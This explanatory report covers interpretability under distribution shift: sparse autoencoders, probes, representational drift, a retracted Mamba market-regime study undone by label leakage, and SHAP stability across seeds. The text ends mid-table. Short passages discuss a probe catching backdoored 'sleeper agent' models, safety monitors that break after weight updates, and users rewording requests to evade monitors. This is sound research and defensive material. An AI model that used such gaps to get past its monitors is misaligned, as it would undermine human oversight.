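# Interpretability under distribution shift in market models and language models

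## Features, circuits, probes and the kinds of distribution shift

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers try to find out which properties of the input a network represents and how it computes its output, and they build tools that read its internal state automatically. Every finding comes from one version of a network and one collection of data, but the world that produces the data changes, and developers often change the network too. How long does a finding stay true, and which kinds of change make it false?

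The answer matters to anyone who relies on an old explanation of a model. A trading firm may want to know whether its forecasting model still uses the signals its analysts found in it last year. An AI company may read a chatbot's internal state to catch dangerous requests, and those readings must stay accurate when users make new kinds of requests or the company updates the chatbot. Most of the field has ignored both problems. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that most of this research "treats a trained model as static" and warn that an explanation that held at one stage of training may not hold at another.

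A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model or monitor and the data it is now applied to. Data are nonstationary if their statistical properties change over time, as those of share prices do.

### What researchers claim to find inside a network

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation, h. The activation for "bank" in a sentence about interest rates differs from the one in a sentence about a river, because the layers have mixed in information from the surrounding words. The network computes h from the input using its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

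A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents some property of the input. For example, researchers find a direction for refusal by averaging a chat model's activations over requests it refuses and subtracting the average over requests it answers. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations pushes the model towards refusing. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it has a causal effect like this, and they caution that the same model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found yet.

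To find features in bulk, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. It has two steps:

f = σ(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

The encoder matrix E turns h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and the function σ sets the weak ones to zero. The decoder matrix D rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training sets E, D and the constants b and c, and penalises both the squared difference between h and ĥ and the number of features active at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. Its dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active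 for any one token. With 16,000 features and a target of 80, about one feature in 200 is active.

A person or another language model proposes a label for each SAE feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of SAEs to language models, describes the distant goal of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. Such a guarantee would hold only while the list stayed accurate.

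Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one task inside it. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. It uses two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. One head records at each position which token came just before. The other finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position. In the example, the current token is B, so the second head finds the C that followed the earlier B and copies it. Barez and colleagues recount that in the models where researchers first studied this circuit, it was absent early in training and formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

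A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to detect a property. The usual kind is linear:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. In a toy network whose activations have two numbers, a probe with w = (1, −1), b = 0 and a threshold of 1 gives an input with h = (3, 1) a score of 2 and flags it. An activation monitor is a probe that a company runs on a deployed model to flag harmful requests or behaviour.

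The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but the threshold matters a good deal under shift. If new data raise every score by 0.5, the AUC is still 0.75, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags all four requests.

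Probes sometimes work very well under new conditions. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a probe from pairs of short dialogues in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the probe identified triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The team explains that the trigger moved the activations so far that many directions would have separated triggered from untriggered cases. A subtler change might be harder for a probe to detect.

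Detecting a property does not show that the network uses it. For that, researchers turn to ablation: they remove a feature or component and see how the output changes. To remove the probe's direction from an activation, they subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(h·w) / (w·w)] w

In the toy network, this turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), which scores zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, that behaviour depended on the direction. If nothing changes, the network may still hold the same information elsewhere. Either way, the result applies to the version of the network the researchers tested.

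*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) groups these methods by the question each can answer. Probing tests whether a network encodes a property, intervening on a component tests whether it causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis is used to identify the algorithm that connects input to output. More detailed claims can become outdated in more ways. But even the claim that a network encodes a property is fragile, because a probe may rely on information the network doesn't use. The probe can then fail while the network's behaviour stays the same.

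A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds may forecast equally well and still differ internally. These differences are the baseline for judging other changes. If an explanation changes between seeds, a researcher who sees it change between 2019 and 2020 cannot assume that the pandemic was the cause.

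### When inputs, answers or weights change

P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer given x. Their product describes the data, so the data can change through either factor. The model's weights can also change, even if the data do not.

In an input shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector that was trained only on data from sunny days and is then applied in rain and snow. What counts as a car has not changed. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. For example, a patient develops resistance to a drug, and the same dose no longer has the same effect. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Barboza and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the data and call the two kinds "virtual" and "real", while some finance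 researchers write "posterior drift" for what this report calls concept drift.

Under an input shift the weights stay fixed, so an old input still produces the old activation, and a circuit still does what it did on the examples used to find it. But these findings may not extend to new inputs. A feature that someone labelled "banking crisis" after reading news from 2008 may respond to any sudden fear. A circuit may handle short sums while the network uses other components for long ones. Probes can also rely on background cues. Barboza and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an image classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture around them and fails on a cow standing on a beach.

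The text used to train an SAE limits what the SAE can learn. He et al. trained their SAEs on educational web pages and measured the reconstruction error on a held-out tenth of the same collection, in passages of 1,024 tokens. A low error on that test is weak evidence that the SAEs would work well on medical records or computer code. Still, the team found SAE features that could steer the chat model towards refusing requests, which is some evidence that an SAE trained on one kind of text can work on another.

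There is also a trap in the definitions. An input shift can look like concept drift from where the probe sits, because the probe compresses many different inputs into one score s. The chance that a case with that score is truly positive is an average over all the inputs that share it:

P(y|s) = Σ P(y|x) P(x|s)

Suppose a monitor gives the same score to questions about cleaning products and to requests for poison recipes. If the two are equally common, half of its flags are correct. If a new group of users asks nine cleaning questions for every request for poison, only one flag in ten is correct, even though the monitor, the model and the definition of harm are the same. Barboza and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where a change in the mix of mild and severe cases changes the observed link between a treatment and recovery, although the treatment works as it did before.

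Concept drift alone does not change a network's activations, because the inputs and weights stay the same. A correct account of a circuit therefore remains correct, as does a feature label that describes the input, such as "mentions a central bank". But a label that describes what happens next in the world, such as "precedes a fall in share prices", can suddenly become false. A probe can also become inaccurate if its target is something outside the network. For example, when a company tightens its rules on what counts as a harmful request, a monitor trained on the old labels still classifies requests by the old rules.

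Watching activations therefore cannot reveal pure concept drift, so someone has to check the model's answers. Oda (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary classifiers in *What Changed?*. Alarms that monitor only inputs miss every pure concept change, while those that track errors also go off during input shifts and misclassify them as concept drift. This confusion costs money because concept drift calls for retraining, while input shift calls for reweighting the existing data or collecting more. Retraining in response to input shift wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less reliable.

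Representational drift is a change over time in a network's activations for the same input, caused by changes in its weights. The term comes from neuroscience. Driscoll and colleagues tracked several hundred brain cells in mice doing a virtual navigation task. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, they found that the link between a cell's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but reorganised over weeks. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* reports that decoders trained to read the task from one day's recordings did progressively worse on later days, even though the mice had already learned to perform almost perfectly.

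The toy network shows how a probe can fail while behaviour stays the same. If an update swaps the two numbers in every activation and also swaps the next layer's corresponding weights, the output is identical for every possible input. But the input that used to give (3, 1) now gives (1, 3), so its score falls from 2 to −2 and the monitor fails to flag it. More generally, if an update multiplies activations by an invertible matrix R and the next layer's weights W become W R⁻¹, then W R⁻¹ R h = W h, and no test of the output can detect the change. The activations still contain all the information, but the probe's w points in the wrong direction.

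Something similar happens in real updates, though less neatly. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on one task after another and passed the same test inputs through every saved version, so any difference in activity had to come from the weights. One network learned 18 cognitive tasks in sequence while rehearsing stored examples of the earlier ones. Its accuracy stayed at or above 0.95 on almost every task at almost every stage, but the correlation between its early and late activity on the same trials fell to 0.59. In an image network, they then added a penalty for changing the old activations. This reduced the drift and preserved the old skill, but made the network worse at learning new tasks. These are small networks, and the penalty may have had other harmful effects, so the result does not prove that learning needs drift. It suggests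 that developers cannot count on freezing a model's internal representations without making it worse at learning.

A weight update can invalidate findings about features, circuits and probes at once. Barez and colleagues report that a probe or SAE from one training checkpoint degrades on another, and that the directions of some features can rotate during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). Current methods for comparing two models cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that has rotated. Circuits can also change, with different components taking over the same algorithm. How much a safety probe degrades in practice after a language model is updated has to be measured.

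In practice, these changes tend to occur together. A bank that retrains its model after a crash has new inputs, a new relation between inputs and outcomes, and new weights. To find out which change made an explanation fail, a researcher has to hold the others constant, as Si and Qin did by keeping their test inputs fixed.

### Why markets are a hard test

Finance has nearly every condition that can make a finding stop holding. Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, note that monthly forecasts of stock returns from economic indicators mostly explain less than 5 per cent of the variation (an R² below 0.05). Even these weak relations change over time. Coqueret and Laguerre regressed US stock returns on economic indicators and past returns, refitting every month on the latest 15 years of data (180 monthly observations). They then searched the coefficients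 for sudden breaks and found several, including November 1963, December 1982 and January 2002. The dates are rough, because the number of breaks depends on a setting chosen to keep the list short, but the coefficients kept changing, even though they are about as simple as an explanation of a model can be.

More data from the past does not cure this. For the simplest case, with uncorrelated predictors and fewer predictors than observations, Coqueret and Laguerre derive the expected squared error in forecasting the predictable part of returns:

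error = (σ² + ‖θ_old‖²) · c/(1 − c) + ‖β_new − β_old‖² + ‖θ_new‖²

In this formula, c is the number of predictors divided by the number of observations, σ² is the noise, β holds the true coefficients of the predictors, and θ holds the coefficients of relevant variables that the forecaster cannot see. "Old" and "new" refer to the periods before and after the change. As the number of observations grows, c and the first term shrink towards zero, but the middle term, the squared distance between the old and new coefficients, does not change.

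They also tested a published trading strategy that expands 15 variables into 600 artificial predictors and refits every month on the latest 12 months. With the same settings, its average monthly return before trading costs was 7.24 per cent in 2005–2019 and 0.52 per cent in 1975–1989. An analyst in 1974 who picked the setting that had worked best until then would have hoped for 5 per cent and earned less than 1 per cent.

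A regime is a period in which a market behaves in a roughly constant way, such as a bull market or a crisis, and practitioners describe regime changes as routine. In Young Cho helps lead machine-learning research at the trading firm Jane Street. On the firm's podcast, in Signals and Threads' *Finding Signal in the Noise* (March 2025), she said that a financial crisis seems to come along roughly every year and that the market works differently afterwards. She contrasted this with recognising handwritten digits, a task that hardly changes over decades. Borrowing a colleague's comparison, she likened financial modelling to building a language model with 100 units of data instead of one, where 99 of the units are garbage and nobody knows which.

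Part of this instability comes from the traders. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, people would buy on Thursday, which would raise Thursday's price and eliminate the Friday rise. Minsky calls markets "anti inductive" because participants find past regularities and, by trading on them, remove them from the future. An analyst who discovers a real and profitable feature inside a market model and trades on it therefore helps remove the pattern it represents, whereas an image classifier that learns to associate cows with pastures does not change where cows are found.

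The interview also gives a practical reason to want explanations that hold outside calm markets. Researchers need them to correct a model when conditions change suddenly. When the pandemic struck, there was no earlier case to learn from. Cho said that with a simple model, a researcher who understood why an effect existed might have a sense of how the model should change, and might even adjust a coefficient by hand. This is much harder with a large neural network. Minsky suggested the name "interventional interpretability" for understanding a model well enough to correct it in this way.

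Markets are a useful test case because next month's return is known next month, whereas nobody can look up afterwards whether a chatbot's user meant harm. But market data are so noisy that an explanation that fails in a new period may never have been true in the old one. Comparing models trained with different random seeds helps, because it shows how much an explanation varies when the market has not changed.

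Market data differs from a language model's training text partly in size. Jane Street takes in tens of terabytes of market data a day, but it has few independent episodes from which to learn how a market behaves after a shock. A 15-year window of monthly returns has 180 observations, and even 21 years of the S&P 500, the span used for one market model whose internals researchers have studied, contain only about 5,300 trading days. By comparison, Barez and colleagues mention research models, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, that learned from 550 billion tokens each. That text is also far more varied, with law, fiction, recipes and computer code side by side, and most of its regularities, such as French grammar, do not vanish once somebody has learned them. Many features of language models should therefore outlast those of market models.

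Language models also face distribution shifts. People use them for tasks their developers did not foresee, and give them whole books or code repositories, which are much longer than the 1,024-token passages on which He and colleagues tested their SAEs. Some users reword a forbidden request until a monitor misses it, which is the closest equivalent in language to traders exploiting a market pattern until it disappears. Developers also update the models often, so even a probe that has worked on every new kind of input may later be applied to a model with different weights.

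## A Mamba model trained on 21 years of S&P 500 data

Some explanations of market models are false from the start. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The researchers had first reported that a network trained on share prices had learned to distinguish bull, bear and sideways markets, and that a classifier reading its SAE features could identify the regime with a perfect score, even in crises. All five of their main findings failed when they added further controls. The revised paper withdraws the findings and explains how the mistake arose.

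### The network and its gate

The network is a small version of Mamba, a design that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced as a faster alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer can look back at every earlier position in its input. Mamba reads one step at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. A gate controls how much of the old state survives each step. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

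h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

Here x_t is the new input, h_t is the state after reading it, and g_t is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. If the state is 2 and the new input is 10, a gate of 0.1 gives a new state of 2.8 and a gate of 0.9 gives 9.2. The network computes the gate from the input, so training can produce a network that barely changes its state after a dull day and mostly replaces it after a dramatic one.

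In the full design, each layer has many channels (512 in this model), and the gate is a positive number Δ_t. In the simple case, g_t = 1 − exp(−Δ_t), so a large Δ_t replaces the state and a Δ_t near zero preserves it. Researchers can read Δ_t directly for every day and channel, so it is a natural place to check whether a network processes crises differently from calm markets.

Roy and colleagues trained a six-layer Mamba with 5.7 million weights on data from January 2004 to December 2025. They used fifty large S&P 500 companies, chosen from historical membership lists because today's list would contain only the firms that survived. The dataset had 206,532 examples, each covering one stock over 60 trading days. The original network had 33 inputs per day. Some described the stock, such as its returns, volatility and trading volume. Others described the whole market, such as the VIX, an index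 of the volatility that option prices imply. The network was trained to predict the stock's return over the next five days. They trained on the earliest 70 per cent of the period, validated on the next 15 per cent and tested on the last 15 per cent.

They then trained SAEs on the network's internal states, allowing 32 active features per input. They used a simple classifier to predict the market regime from the feature strengths, and argued that if it succeeded, the network must have organised its representations of markets by regime.

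### How the days got their labels

Price data have no regime labels, so Roy and colleagues generated them with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM assumes that the market is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own typical pattern of returns and volatility, and its own probability of switching to another state the next day. A fitting procedure searches for the patterns and probabilities that make the observed data most likely. The fitted model then gives the most likely state for each day.

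A single bad day may not be enough for an HMM to infer a crisis. Suppose the market has two states, calm and crisis, each with a 98 per cent chance of continuing into the next day, and a 3 per cent fall in share prices is ten times as likely in a crisis as in a calm market. If the market was certainly calm yesterday, such a fall today makes the probability of a crisis 0.02 × 10 / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98), or 17 per cent. A second such fall tomorrow would raise it to 69 per cent.

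The HMM had three states and used four daily series: the S&P 500's return, its 20-day volatility, the gap between 10-year and 3-month Treasury yields, and the stock market's return minus the risk-free interest rate. The researchers named the state with the highest average return "bull", the one with the lowest "bear" and the third "sideways". Of the 4,692 labelled days, 50.0 per cent were bull, 37.8 per cent sideways and 12.2 per cent bear.

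These proportions are not unusual. *libhmm* (2026), a paper on software for fitting HMMs, fits a similar three-state model to S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2022 and puts 49 per cent of days in the bullish state. But the choice of procedure can change the labels substantially. *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (Allain and Kogelbauer, 2026) fits four-state HMMs to twelve monthly indicators and compares three ways of linking the fitted states to economic names. Depending on the method, "expansion" covers 37, 58 or 79 per cent of the months since 1990. Under one method, 17.1 per cent of "fragile" months fall in official recessions, compared with 15.1 per cent of "crisis" months. So a network that fails to reproduce one set of regime labels may still represent something that another analyst would call a regime.

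The labels also benefit from hindsight. Roy and colleagues describe a single HMM for the whole sample, and Allain and Kogelbauer warn that such a fit lets future observations affect how earlier months are grouped. *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) reports that regimes inferred in real time usually switch about twice as often as regimes fitted afterwards. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) adds that HMM errors are most common at the start and end of the data, and real-time labels are always at the end. A network that sees only the past 60 days should therefore struggle to match hindsight labels around turning points, so a perfect score was itself a warning sign.

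### From a perfect score to 0.398

The original network's inputs included several of the series that the HMM had used to compute the labels. The network also had a second output, an auxiliary head, which the researchers trained to classify the regime. They tried five weights between 0 and 0.5 for this task in the training objective and chose 0.1, partly because it gave the "cleanest separation of regimes in the hidden states". They had therefore tuned the network partly to show the structure that they later reported finding in it.

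Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs or training reveal the answer that a test requires it to work out. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, gives the example of predicting sepsis from records that include antibiotics. Doctors typically prescribe the antibiotics after the diagnosis, so a model can score well by detecting the prescription. The mistake is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, traced leakage and related errors in 329 papers across 17 fields, and Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, reports that their running list had reached 648 papers by mid-2024.

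The leak is less obvious in the Mamba study than in the sepsis example because market-wide series are legitimate inputs for forecasting returns. They became a problem only when the researchers treated a label computed from those series as evidence of what the network had learned.

For the controlled version, Roy and colleagues removed three inputs (the VIX, the yield-curve spread and the market's return minus the risk-free rate) and switched off the auxiliary head. The classifier's score on the same HMM labels fell from 1.00 to 0.398.

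Both numbers are macro-F1 scores. For one regime, say bear, precision is the share of days the classifier calls bear that really are bear, and recall is the share of real bear days that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three regimes' F1 scores, so a rare regime counts as much as a common one. Accuracy is the share of all days classified correctly, so common regimes count for more. In the controlled test, accuracy was still 0.776, but a classifier that hardly ever identifies a bear market could score that high. For example, if 78 per cent of the test days were bull days, a classifier that labels every day "bull" would have an accuracy of 0.78. Its F1 would be 0.88 for bull and zero for the other two regimes, giving a macro-F1 of 0.29.

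Whether 0.398 is a good score depends on what else can reach it. Roy and colleagues compared several methods on the HMM labels and on a composite label built to be disjoint from the network's inputs:

| Method | Macro-F1, HMM labels | Macro-F1, disjoint labels |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, trained Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| SAE features, untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Linear classifier on Mamba's hidden state | 0.346 | 0.334 |
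| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 0.269 | 0.347 |
| Random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The untrained Mamba is the most informative comparison. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about markets, but its activations still depend on the inputs. Volatile days therefore produce different activations from other days, and a classifier can use those differences even though the network is untrained. The trained network beat this control by only 0.034, so nearly all of its score could have come from input information that any network with this architecture would pass through. Researchers also use untrained networks as controls for SAEs on language models.

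The random baseline, by contrast, is nearly useless. A classifier that chose evenly among three regimes at random would score at least about 0.17 on a large test set, however the days were divided among the regimes, so 0.077 is too low. Comparing 0.398 only with that figure would suggest that the network had learned a great deal about regimes.

Logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, identified regimes from the raw inputs better than the SAE features did. Kapoor and Narayanan found something similar in research on predicting civil wars, where complex models lost their supposed advantage over logistic regression after data leakage was corrected. The Mamba result shows that the SAE did not make regimes any easier to read than they already were in the inputs, but it does not prove that the network had discarded all information about them.

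On the disjoint labels, the SAE features scored 0.343 and logistic regression on the raw inputs scored 0.341, against a floor of 0.315. No method got far above the floor, so the inputs may contain too little usable information about these labels for any network to represent. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether this network organised the available information well.

To find out which part of the original design had produced the perfect score, the researchers trained networks with each combination of the two suspects:

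| | Auxiliary head on | Auxiliary head off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking inputs included | 1.00 | about 0.37–0.40 |
| Leaking inputs removed | about 0.37–0.40 | 0.398 |

Both the leaking inputs and the auxiliary head were necessary, plausibly because the inputs made the regime label easy to compute and the head trained the network to compute it. Training only to forecast returns did not require the network to combine the inputs into a label, and without the leaking inputs, some of the information needed for the label was missing.

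Removing either the leaking inputs or the auxiliary head was enough to make the perfect score disappear. This suggests that either check alone would have exposed the error, although the paper calls its four controls "jointly necessary". The untrained network served a different purpose, which was to test whether the remaining 0.398 reflected anything learned in training.

The controls also have flaws. The researchers removed the VIX, which the HMM had not used, but kept the 20-day volatility of the S&P 500, one of the HMM's four inputs, among the network's inputs, so some leakage remained in the "controlled" network. This probably strengthens the negative result, because the network failed to beat the simple comparisons even with some help.

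The text also contains leftovers from the earlier version. The limitations section lists survivorship bias from using all S&P 500 companies for the whole period, although the method describes a historically valid set of fifty. It also attributes a "very high" classification accuracy to overlapping inputs, but the revised study no longer reports that accuracy. The network description still includes 33 inputs and an auxiliary head. These contradictions make the study harder to reproduce exactly, but they threaten its main conclusion less, since neither survivorship bias nor extra leakage would be likely to hide real regime features.

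### Why the crisis tests did not expose the error

Before the reversal, the researchers tested the classifier on a later period, the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 crash and earlier episodes of market stress. It scored 0.9997 in the later period and around 1.00 in every crisis. They also shuffled the labels and confirmed that the score dropped.

None of these tests could have caught the mistake, because the same HMM had produced the labels in every period. Share prices behaved very differently in 2008 and 2017, so P(x) changed, but P(y|x) hardly could, because y was close to a fixed formula applied to x. A network that had learned the formula would pass in any year. Shuffling the labels broke their link to the formula, so the score fell. That drop showed that the link was real, but could not show where it came from.

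Splitting the data by date protects against a different error, the inflated scores that random splits can produce when patterns change over time. Roth compared random and time-ordered splits on datasets with such changes and found that random splits inflated AUC by 0.023 on average. But splitting by date doesn't help when the inputs already contain the answer, because the later data contains it too.

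A better crisis test uses labels from an outside source. Roy and colleagues left out one crisis at a time and tried to identify US recessions as dated by the National Bureau of Economic Research. For the COVID-19 recession, which they considered the only well-posed case, balanced accuracy was 0.534 with SAE features and 0.535 with raw inputs, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One very unusual recession cannot settle much by itself, but the result agrees with the other controlled results.

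### The other findings

The first version had described layer 2 as a crisis detector and layers 3 and 4 as noise filters, and had claimed that between 497 and 512 of the 512 channels in each layer carried information about the regime. The evidence came from a test of statistical significance, which will detect extremely small differences when there are some 200,000 observations. The observations were also not independent, because fifty stocks share the same market regime on any given day.

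Under the controls, the average gate value in every layer and regime lay between about 0.717 and 0.732. In the first layer it was 0.725 in bear markets and 0.718 in bull markets. In the simple one-number version of Mamba, those values correspond to keeping 48.4 and 48.8 per cent of the old state each day, a difference too small to matter to a trader. Yet in some layers the regime explained up to 17 per cent of the variation in the average gate. Both findings can be right if the gate hardly varies, because the regime then explains a fair share of a very small variation.

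The researchers had also claimed that certain SAE features were responsible for processing bear markets. They had selected the features that differed most between regimes, ablated them, and found that the network's internal states changed far more on bear days. This test was circular because the features had been chosen for their link to the regime labels. When the team ignored the labels and selected features by how much they varied, ablation had almost the same effect in all three regimes (0.995 in bear markets, 0.990 in sideways ones and 0.982 in bull ones), and the apparent bear-market circuit disappeared.

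Roy and colleagues conclude from one ablation only that the features are connected to the output. Removing all the features in use in the last layer raised the network's squared forecasting error by 0.122, while removing the same number of random features raised it by 0.00002. But the error before ablation was only about 0.0018, and a constant forecast would have done about as well as the network, so the ablation did not remove any forecasting ability. The increase of 0.122 means that the damaged network was producing wild forecasts.

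The regime-change detector failed too. It compared the SAE features on consecutive days and raised an alarm when they changed unusually sharply. With the threshold at the 98th percentile, about 93 of the 4,647 days tested would trigger an alarm. Precision was 0.022, so about two of those alarms fell on a day when the regime changed. To estimate chance precision, the researchers shifted the series of true changes in time 1,000 times, always by at least 60 days, and rescored the same alarms. The average precision was 0.021. An alternative detector based on jumps in the gate had a precision of 0.024, which was also within the range of chance.

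An alarm passes this test only if it falls on exactly the right day. A detector that reliably reacted two weeks late would fail, though it might still be very useful to a risk manager. People and quantitative models typically need several weeks of losses to confirm a bear market, according to *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals*. The result rules out the original claim of 100 per cent precision, which was based on very few alarms, but the model could still contain a slower signal.

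A handful of features survived, and they rise and fall with financial stress. One has a correlation of 0.79 with the St. Louis Fed Financial Stress Index. Another has a correlation of 0.77 with the index and 0.72 with official recessions. Roy and colleagues give these features more weight than those that track stock-market volatility (with correlations up to 0.84), because volatility is one of the network's inputs, while they describe the stress index as disjoint from the inputs.

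That description is too generous, because a feature could follow the stress index simply by passing on the network's inputs. The St. Louis Fed explains that the index combines 18 series into one number that captures their common movement. Its *STLFSI Key* lists the components of the original index, which include the VIX, the yield-curve spread and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds. The study used the fourth version, which the St. Louis Fed says still has 18 indicators of the same three types. The controlled network no longer received the VIX or the yield-curve spread, but it kept a measure of the extra yield on risky bonds and the volatility measures, which move closely with the VIX.

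The paper acknowledges much of this. Its features correlated at most modestly with two other indices, which measure investors' fear of a crash and the volatility of volatility, and it concludes that the surviving features probably encode volatility in the inputs. Computing the same correlations for the untrained network would show how much of the match required learning. For now, "volatile market" is the safest label for these features, though it might describe the data more than the network.

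### What the result says about other market models

The controlled network could not forecast returns. Its R² was about −0.008, slightly worse than predicting the average return every time. This limits what we can learn from the study about interpretability. Training creates useful internal structure when that structure reduces errors, and there is no sign that anything this network learned reduced errors outside the training data. Finding no regime features in it is about as unsurprising as finding no grammar in a language model that produces gibberish. The result may not apply to a trading firm's profitable model.

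The same problem undermines the study's only direct test of an input shift. When Roy and colleagues added strong random noise to the inputs, Mamba's squared error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0325, while a comparison Transformer's error barely changed. The Transformer's stable error may not reflect robustness, because a model that gives nearly the same forecast for every input would produce the same result. The researchers rightly decline to rank the two models.

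There is good evidence that forecasting networks can represent hidden market conditions when doing so helps with the task. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated a market of six assets in which a hidden variable controlled each asset's volatility. They trained small networks to predict the next day's squared return, a noisy measure of volatility, from the previous 21 days of returns. The networks were never given the hidden variable, but a linear probe on their activations recovered it with an R² between 0.80 and 0.91 when volatility followed a year-long cycle.

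Three differences from the Mamba study probably matter here. Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns. The simulation also gave Huang and Wang a true answer to test against, whereas an HMM's regimes are themselves a guess. And they found that the signal depended on a learned projection and the normalisation step after it, so raw information flowing through random weights does not explain their result. But their simulated market followed the same rules throughout. The experiment shows that real hidden-state features can form, but it did not test whether they would last through a change like those of 2008 or 2020.

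We cannot answer that question from the Mamba study either, because Roy and colleagues trained the network on one stretch of history and did not refit it as new data arrived. With only one set of weights, we cannot measure representational drift. One could measure it by retraining the network every year or so and comparing the versions on fixed inputs, as Si and Qin did.

It would also need to stop the labels from drifting. Allain and Kogelbauer point out that when an analyst refits an HMM with new data, a state that used to capture widening credit spreads may start to include months of rising commodity prices while keeping the name "crisis". A stable feature in the network would then seem to lose its meaning. They tie the names to a few well-known episodes, such as October 2008 and March 2020, and require every new fit to label those episodes the same way. Even so, their model labelled all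 three of the inflationary months they had picked from 2022 as crises before those months entered its training data.

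## Explanations of market predictors across random seeds and market periods

An explanation of a market model can depend even on the random seed. Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this effect in a Bank of England staff paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*. The paper is now a historical reference point, and more recent studies of market models mostly compare explanations between periods.

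The team trained many networks to predict which of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan would default (22 per cent did), and many others to predict share returns from daily data on 75 companies in the FTSE 100 index. The networks for each task had the same training data but differed in the seed, the length of training, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the size of the hidden layer and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). The share-price networks were LSTMs and GRUs, a similar recurrent design. The team tested them on a calm period (2005–2006) and on the financial crisis (July 2007 to December 2008).

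### How SHAP divides up a forecast

To explain the networks, Kumar and colleagues used SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP takes the difference between one forecast and a reference forecast and divides it among the inputs. The share of input i is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's forecast using only the inputs in S. The result is the average change in the forecast when input i is added, over every order in which the inputs could be added. Most networks can't run with an input missing, so SHAP puts a reference value in its place, often the input's average.

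Suppose a model forecasts a monthly return of 1.0 per cent with no inputs, 0.4 with only volatility, 1.2 with only momentum (the recent price trend), and 0.4 with both. Volatility lowers the forecast by 0.6 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.7. Momentum raises the forecast by 0.2 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.1. The two values add up to −0.6, the difference between the forecast with both inputs and the forecast with none.

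For a linear model the formula becomes very simple:

φ_i = w_i (x_i − x̄_i)

Here w_i is the model's weight on the input and x̄_i is the input's average. To rank inputs for a whole dataset, analysts usually average each input's absolute SHAP values over all cases.

### What a new seed changed

For every pair of networks, Kumar and colleagues computed the average difference between their SHAP values and rescaled it so that the most similar pair scored 100 and the least similar scored 0. They did the same for predictions. A regression then estimated how many points of similarity each change of setting cost. These are the estimates for a change of seed:

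| Networks | Points lost, explanations | Points lost, predictions |
|---|---|---|
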